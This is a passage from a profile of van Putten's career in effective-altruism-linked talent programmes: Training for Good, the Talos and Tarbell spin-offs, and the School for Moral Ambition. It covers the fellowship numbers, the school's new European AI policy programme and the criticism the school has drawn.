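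The documented work fits that plan. Gardhouse advised on implementing the Act, and the unnamed co-chair worked on the code of practice, which experts began drafting only after the Act had become law. Bregman named no fellow, amendment or article, and neither Training for Good nor Talos has publicly credited a fellow with a provision of the Act. Fellows could still have contributed without credit, because think tanks often publish under their own name and junior staff rarely get credit for a sentence in a law. But a significant contribution from a few people on short placements would be remarkable, and Talos, which needed donors, had good reason to advertise one. Bregman's claim is probably exaggerated, but fellows have helped put the Act into practice, which may matter as much as shaping its text.

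### Talos, Tarbell and van Putten's departure

Training for Good's other surviving programme, the Tarbell Fellowship, was for journalists. Crosson announced it in September 2022 as a year of support for people early in their careers who wanted to cover global poverty, animal welfare or threats to human survival. Fellows would receive $35,000 to $50,000, weekly training, two weeks in Oxford and fortnightly calls with an experienced journalist. The programme drew over 950 applications for at most ten places, about thirty times as many applications as the policy fellowship received that year.

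Tarbell's subject soon narrowed. In September 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $999,000 for Tarbell and Training for Good's general costs. The grant page from Good Ventures, the foundation that funded the grant, described a fellowship for journalists covering emerging technologies, especially AI. Its successor, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, received a further $816,000 in November 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* (2026).

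By then Training for Good had split in two. In December 2023 it advertised for an executive director to launch a separate Talos Institute, with the EU fellowship as its main programme, and by the following spring Talos was describing itself as independent. It soon became the Talos Network and renamed the fellowship after itself. Talos and Tarbell, the other half, each had a budget of more than $1.5 million in 2024. Late that year Crosson was running Tarbell and serving as interim executive director of Talos. He was about to leave Talos to concentrate on Tarbell, and Talos was looking for a chief executive.

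No document gives the date van Putten left Training for Good. He met Bregman in June 2023 and was a co-founder of the School for Moral Ambition by March 2024, so he probably left between those dates. He is not on the team list in Conrad's application, which names Crosson as Training for Good's only founder. Most of the fellowship's growth came after van Putten left. About 30 people had taken part by December 2023, and Talos Network counted 130 alumni in 2026.

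Talos is now trying to create organisations as well as fill jobs in existing ones. Its alumni have already co-founded several, including the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in France and the KIRA Center. In 2026 Talos began testing an incubation track within the fellowship. It also plans a separate programme for founders, similar to the one that produced Training for Good, starting in February 2027.

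Talos has also started a Policy Leaders Programme for experienced professionals. Opportunities for Youth's *Top Artificial Intelligence Safety, Governance, Security, and Policy Fellowships Open for Applications* (2026) describes two versions. One gives people with at least eight years' experience a 12-month placement in Brussels at €5,000 a month, and the other is for people with at least twelve years' experience who want to work on AI governance in their existing jobs. Both include six weeks of part-time online training and a week in Brussels. The programme is much closer to the fellowship Bregman described than van Putten's was, and it is aimed at the mid-career professionals van Putten had tried to reach at EA Netherlands. Talos says it does not yet know whether these professionals will achieve more than graduates do.

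## What does he do at the School for Moral Ambition, and what does he argue?

Van Putten returned to working with mid-career professionals well before Talos did. In June 2023 he met Rutger Bregman, who was writing a book about "moral ambition", the drive to be among the best at solving the world's biggest problems rather than at earning money or titles. Bregman wanted to build an organisation around the idea and was looking for people who knew how to do it. On the School for Moral Ambition's website, Bregman says that when he heard about Training for Good's fellowship, he asked whether they could scale it up and draw people out of oil, tobacco, pharmaceuticals and finance as well as technology.

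The school launched in the Netherlands in March 2024 with a team of fifteen, at the same time as the book. Its other founders were Harald Dunnink, a designer who had helped start the news site De Correspondent; Julia van Boven, who had worked at a bank for seven years; and Ruben Timmerman, an entrepreneur who first joined as a funder. According to Stanford, Bregman has named another model besides Training for Good, the American consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who recruited Ivy League graduates to work on federal legislation around 1970. Van Boven's part of the school, small discussion groups called Circles, is modelled on the groups Sheryl Sandberg set up for ambitious women.

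Van Putten ran the fellowships at first and was fellowship director when the first cohort began in September 2024. By December 2025 he was executive director, and Barend Bos, who had helped him select that cohort, had taken over the fellowships.

### What he kept from Training for Good and what he changed

The school's researchers began with a list of more than 30 neglected problems. They spent about 1,000 hours on it and interviewed more than 50 experts, according to *Put your ideals to work* on Bregman's website. That averages about a working week per problem, though they presumably spent far more on the finalists. They chose the tobacco industry and the "protein transition", a shift from animal farming towards other sources of protein. In *The Moral Ambition Fellowships Explained*, the school says it looks for problems that are "sizable, solvable, and sorely overlooked", and also asks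 where talented generalists can achieve the most. That question favours causes that need lawyers, campaigners and strategists over those that mainly need scientists.

Van Putten and three colleagues chose the first cohort of 22 people from 653 applicants in four rounds over two months, as the school reported in *Meet the Inaugural Cohort of the Moral Ambition Fellowships*. Twelve went into food and ten into tobacco control. They had a week of workshops, two weeks of self-study and a stay in Brussels, followed by six months at organisations such as the World Health Organization and the European Policy Centre.

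The school took its sequence of study, time in Brussels and placement almost unchanged from the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, but it recruits different people. Training for Good took students and recent graduates into one field on a modest stipend. *Europe's biggest policy fights need more than politicians* (2026), by van Putten, describes how the school pays a salary to people who typically have at least five years' experience. It places them across several causes. He says experienced people are useful to their hosts from the first day. They also have more to lose by joining, and Johanneke Tummers, a former consultant in the first cohort, gave up about half her salary.

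Choosing older people makes the programme's counterfactual impact easier to guess, at least for some fellows. Eline Goethals, who had spent her career in advertising and had promoted tobacco on one occasion, would probably not have joined a tobacco control institute without the fellowship. But the school also admits people who already worked in the field. The fellowship may well have helped them, but it did not move them out of a wasted career. Laura Graen, in the second cohort, had more than two decades of experience in tobacco control, and Yogi Hendlin, a current fellow, has researched it for twenty years.

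### What became of the first cohort

*Two Years Ago, We Started a Movement. Here's Our Impact So Far*, which the school published in December 2025, reports that 16 of the first 22 fellows were still active in their new fields. The underlying report covers the period up to 31 October, according to *Our impact*. The fellowship had ended in April, so the figure describes roughly the first six months afterwards, when some people would still have been finishing projects or looking for work.

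Several individual results are impressive. Erin Roman became director of the Smoke Free Partnership, the Brussels coalition that had hosted her. Joachim Verheyen and Alex Nedeltchev founded Impact Unfiltered, which campaigns for stricter tobacco rules. Work by Katrien Martens and Marin Vandamme grew into The Protein Project. All three organisations have since hosted fellows, so the work of earlier fellows is beginning to provide placements for new ones.

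The school's boldest policy claim is that Verheyen contributed to the passage of stricter tobacco laws in Moldova, where he testified before parliament a few months into his fellowship. Parliament was already debating the laws when he arrived, and nobody has shown how much his testimony mattered.

Fellows rated the programme 6 out of 7, and hosts rated their fellows 9.4 out of 10. Hosts had good reason to be generous, since the school had paid for an experienced professional to work for them for six months. The number of hosts who later hired their fellow with their own money would be better evidence, and van Putten writes that "several" did.

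### Ninety-two fellows or hundreds

The School for Moral Ambition says it has placed 92 fellows since 2024 in organisations working on tobacco, factory farming and tax fairness. *Follow our fellows* also lists 92 people.

| Group | Food | Tobacco | Tax | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort, 2024–25 | 12 | 10 | – | – | 22 |
| Second cohort, 2025–26 | 10 | 6 | – | – | 16 |
| Current fellows | 21 | 10 | 11 | – | 42 |
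| Harvard students, summer 2026 | – | – | – | 12 | 12 |
| **Total** | **43** | **26** | **11** | **12** | **92** |

Only 38 of the 92 have completed the professional fellowship. Another 42 are still in it, ten of them part-time. The remaining twelve are students who spent a summer at a non-profit or company, and most of their hosts are unrelated to the three causes. One student worked at Vita Coco, which sells coconut water, and another at a legal aid office in Florida.

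According to his 2026 speaker biography for European Forum Alpbach, van Putten has trained "hundreds of policy entrepreneurs" in AI governance, tobacco control and the food transition. The school's food and tobacco fellowships have had 69 participants, including current fellows. The school has had no AI fellowship, so the AI share must come mainly from Training for Good, where about 30 people had gone through the EU fellowship by the end of 2023. Together, these programmes account for about 100 people. Adding every Talos alumnus up to 2026 would bring the total to almost 200, but most of them joined after he had left. "Hundreds" is plausible only if it includes people who attended shorter workshops, which involve a few days of career planning, much less than a seven-month fellowship.

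The school is also recruiting younger people again, because it says it had underestimated the differences between the American and European job markets. Its first Harvard fellowship had 121 applicants for twelve places, each with a $15,000 stipend. Bregman (2026) announced the same programme for Princeton, Brown, Vanderbilt and Stanford in *If you've lost faith in this generation, watch this five-minute video*. With twelve students on each of the five campuses, stipends alone would cost $900,000 a year. Anna Russell profiled Bregman for *The New Yorker* in December 2026, and RealClearPolitics introduced her article, in *Keeping the Best and the Brightest Out of BS Jobs* (2026), by asking whether Ivy Leaguers can be persuaded.

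### His return to AI

Van Putten's early work at the school had little to do with AI. The notes to his interview on *The Existential Hope Podcast*, released on 15 April 2026, still listed tax fairness and democracy as the school's next causes. By the summer the school was calling AI its newest cause and advertising for a *Policy Expert AI in Europe*. Van Putten posted the vacancy and leads the programme. He planned a team of three: himself, a programme assistant and the new expert, who would be based in Brussels or Paris from November.

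The programme aims to get talented people working on AI and to introduce experts to the officials who write the rules. The policy expert would deal directly with European institutions and national ministries, write opinion pieces and briefings, often for colleagues or allied experts to publish, and build relationships with journalists. Candidates needed at least six years' experience, some of it in policy, and a sense of what to say in public and what to keep "in the room". This work is advocacy, whereas the EU fellowship mainly prepared people for jobs elsewhere. At the Dutch foreign ministry in 2021, van Putten and his colleagues had tried hard not to look like lobbyists.

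In the vacancy, the school argues that Europe has more influence over the safety of powerful AI than it uses. Every advanced AI chip depends on machines built in the Netherlands, and European rules affect companies far outside the EU. Europe also has some influence through other parts of the supply chain, data centres, technical standards and access to its market. The school expects other middle powers to become partners, because they would rather not leave AI to a few companies and the governments closest to them. It singles out the dangers of cyberattacks and of economic dependence so deep that another country could exploit it.

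The school's general description of the cause is gloomier. In it, the school says the United States has 74 per cent of the world's computing power and Europe under 7 per cent, and argues that whoever owns that power writes the rules. If that were strictly true, a European policy programme would have little point. The vacancy gives such a programme a purpose, since a country that controls something the owners of computing power need can bargain with them. But this works only if European governments are willing to withhold machines or market access, which would do some harm to their own companies, and the school does not say what they should demand in return. It also takes no position in the vacancy on a pause in AI development, licences for developers or changes to the AI Act.

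It is too early to judge the programme by its results. The new expert was due to start in November 2026, and the school has not announced any fellows for the programme.

### What he argues about careers

Van Putten's main argument is that public-interest causes lack skilled people. In his 2026 article, he writes that the organisations trying to reform European food, tobacco and tax policy have good ideas and enough political will behind them, but lack the lawyers, economists, strategists and communicators who can turn a proposal into law. He argues that many such people exist but the labour market steers them into companies, and that a salaried fellowship with training and colleagues gives them a credible way to move into public-interest work.

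His own description of the problem suggests that the advocacy groups lack money as much as people. He calls them underfunded and notes that private firms can pay several times their salaries. A group that cannot afford a lawyer still won't be able to afford one when the fellowship ends. The school itself reported in 2025 that financial and political pressure on civil society was making it harder for fellows to continue in their new fields. The fellowship helps most where a group has money for a post but cannot find or attract the right person. It also helps where a fellow can raise money for a new organisation, as some of the first cohort did.

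The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes hopeful visions of technology, produced the April interview. Its summary of *How to build a career that actually changes the world* mentions three main bottlenecks that keep talented people from high-impact work, but doesn't name them. The school has described three practical obstacles: paying the rent while retraining, gaining credibility in a new sector, and finding the right role before knowing the field. These may be the same three, but the description comes from the school, not van Putten. The interview also covered why movements fail, whether moral ambition is only for the privileged, and how rising living costs keep people in well-paid jobs. According to the time stamps in the episode notes, van Putten went from a thesis on wasted talent into consultancy.

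He has been more specific in online comments, several of them from his years at Training for Good. In one he called well-roundedness a good predictor of success in policy, consulting and private equity. He thought sport, board positions and student jobs teach people to read social norms, persist and handle complicated relationships. He based this on his most successful friends and said it was not scientific proof. But someone who looks only at successful people cannot tell whether unsuccessful people were just as well-rounded.

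In another comment, van Putten argued that decent wages and stipends would attract people from poorer families, who often grow up believing they must secure their own finances first. He expected this to bring more talent, a less elitist reputation and a wider range of ideas about which problems matter. He knew "plenty of anecdotes" of people who had turned down such careers over pay. His argument is plausible, and the school acts on it by paying salaries. But selecting people for their impressive careers has the opposite effect. Many of the school's fellows come from firms such as McKinsey, Accenture and PwC, and it has not published figures on their family backgrounds that would show which effect is stronger.

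He also wrote that he had heard of several people under thirty with relatively large influence on AI and biosecurity policy in the European Commission. He suggested that newer policy areas give young officials opportunities that older ones, such as animal welfare, do not. His evidence is hearsay, but it would explain why he designed a programme for graduates in AI policy and one for experienced professionals in food and tobacco, where the industries have lobbied for decades. If he is right, these opportunities will disappear as more people enter AI policy. His own vacancy requires at least six years' experience, which suggests that this may already be happening.

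### Criticism from the left and from effective altruists

Most published criticism of the school is about Bregman and his book, and concerns van Putten only because he runs the organisation. *Rich and Successful Enough to Be Moral* (Jacobin, 2025) argues that Bregman reduces morality to self-help by addressing successful people and distrusting systemic change. *How Elites Rebrand Power as Virtue* (CounterPunch, 2025) is harsher, arguing that a movement paid for by billionaires cannot threaten them.

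The school's choice of work is a fair answer to much of this criticism, because its fellows try to change systems: agricultural subsidies, tobacco law and taxes on extreme wealth. The tax fellowship is a partnership with the economist Gabriel Zucman, and one fellow works with Patriotic Millionaires on bills that would raise taxes on the rich. The criticism of the school's funding is harder to dismiss. The school takes no money from governments or companies, names its largest funders and receives all of Bregman's proceeds from the book. But it accepts money from wealthy individuals and foundations, and readers cannot tell from its disclosures which causes it might have chosen with other donors.

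Some critics object to the school being selective. The blogger Louwrentius (2026) called it elitist and dismissed its impact report as testimonials and anecdotes. The founders had anticipated the charge of elitism and created the Circles, which are free and open to anyone, partly to address it. More than 1,400 people had joined a Circle by late 2025. The criticism of the report is overstated, because the report also includes a count of people who stayed in their fields, though no outsider has checked that count.

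In *'Moral Ambition' Is Too Ambitious, and Not Ambitious Enough* (Oxford Political Review, 2025), the reviewer makes a philosophical objection: Bregman never explains what he means by the "moral" in his title. The school's three criteria only partly answer this. They help people compare problems once they have decided what counts as harm, but they cannot determine how much a farmed chicken's suffering matters compared with a smoker's death. The school avoids having to choose between these problems by working on both.

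Effective altruists complain instead that the school took their ideas without credit. *Thoughts on Moral Ambition by Rutger Bregman*, a review on the movement's online forum, recommends the book but notes that it leans on examples from effective altruism while rarely discussing the movement. In the comments, an organiser from Barcelona called the three criteria a copy of the movement's own test of importance, tractability and neglectedness, and described some passages as uncomfortably close to plagiarism. She also worried that if her group approached a new Circle in the city, its members might never have heard of any connection to effective altruism and might distrust people from a movement with a worse reputation.

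Others defended the separation. Effective altruism had lost much of its public standing after the collapse of FTX, whose founder was one of its best-known donors, and one commenter saw no reason for a new charity to inherit that reputation. Another thought Bregman wanted a broader movement, which needed time to develop its own culture. A similar debate took place under *Effective altruism is stumbling. Can 'moral ambition' replace it?*, where one participant found the two sets of ideas almost identical and another replied that reaching millions of people would take several movements. These are good reasons for a separate name, but they don't explain the missing credit, which would have been easy to include in a book with more than 500 footnotes.

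Van Putten's career is one of the clearest links between the two movements. The school introduces him as a "former consultant", and Bregman's account of its founding mentions Charity Entrepreneurship and Training for Good but not effective altruism or EA Netherlands. Van Putten had long been cautious about the effective altruism label, as his advice to future political candidates showed. James Herbert, a later co-director of EA Netherlands, seems untroubled, and calls the school a more mainstream, career-focused offshoot and his own organisation its "nerdier cousin".
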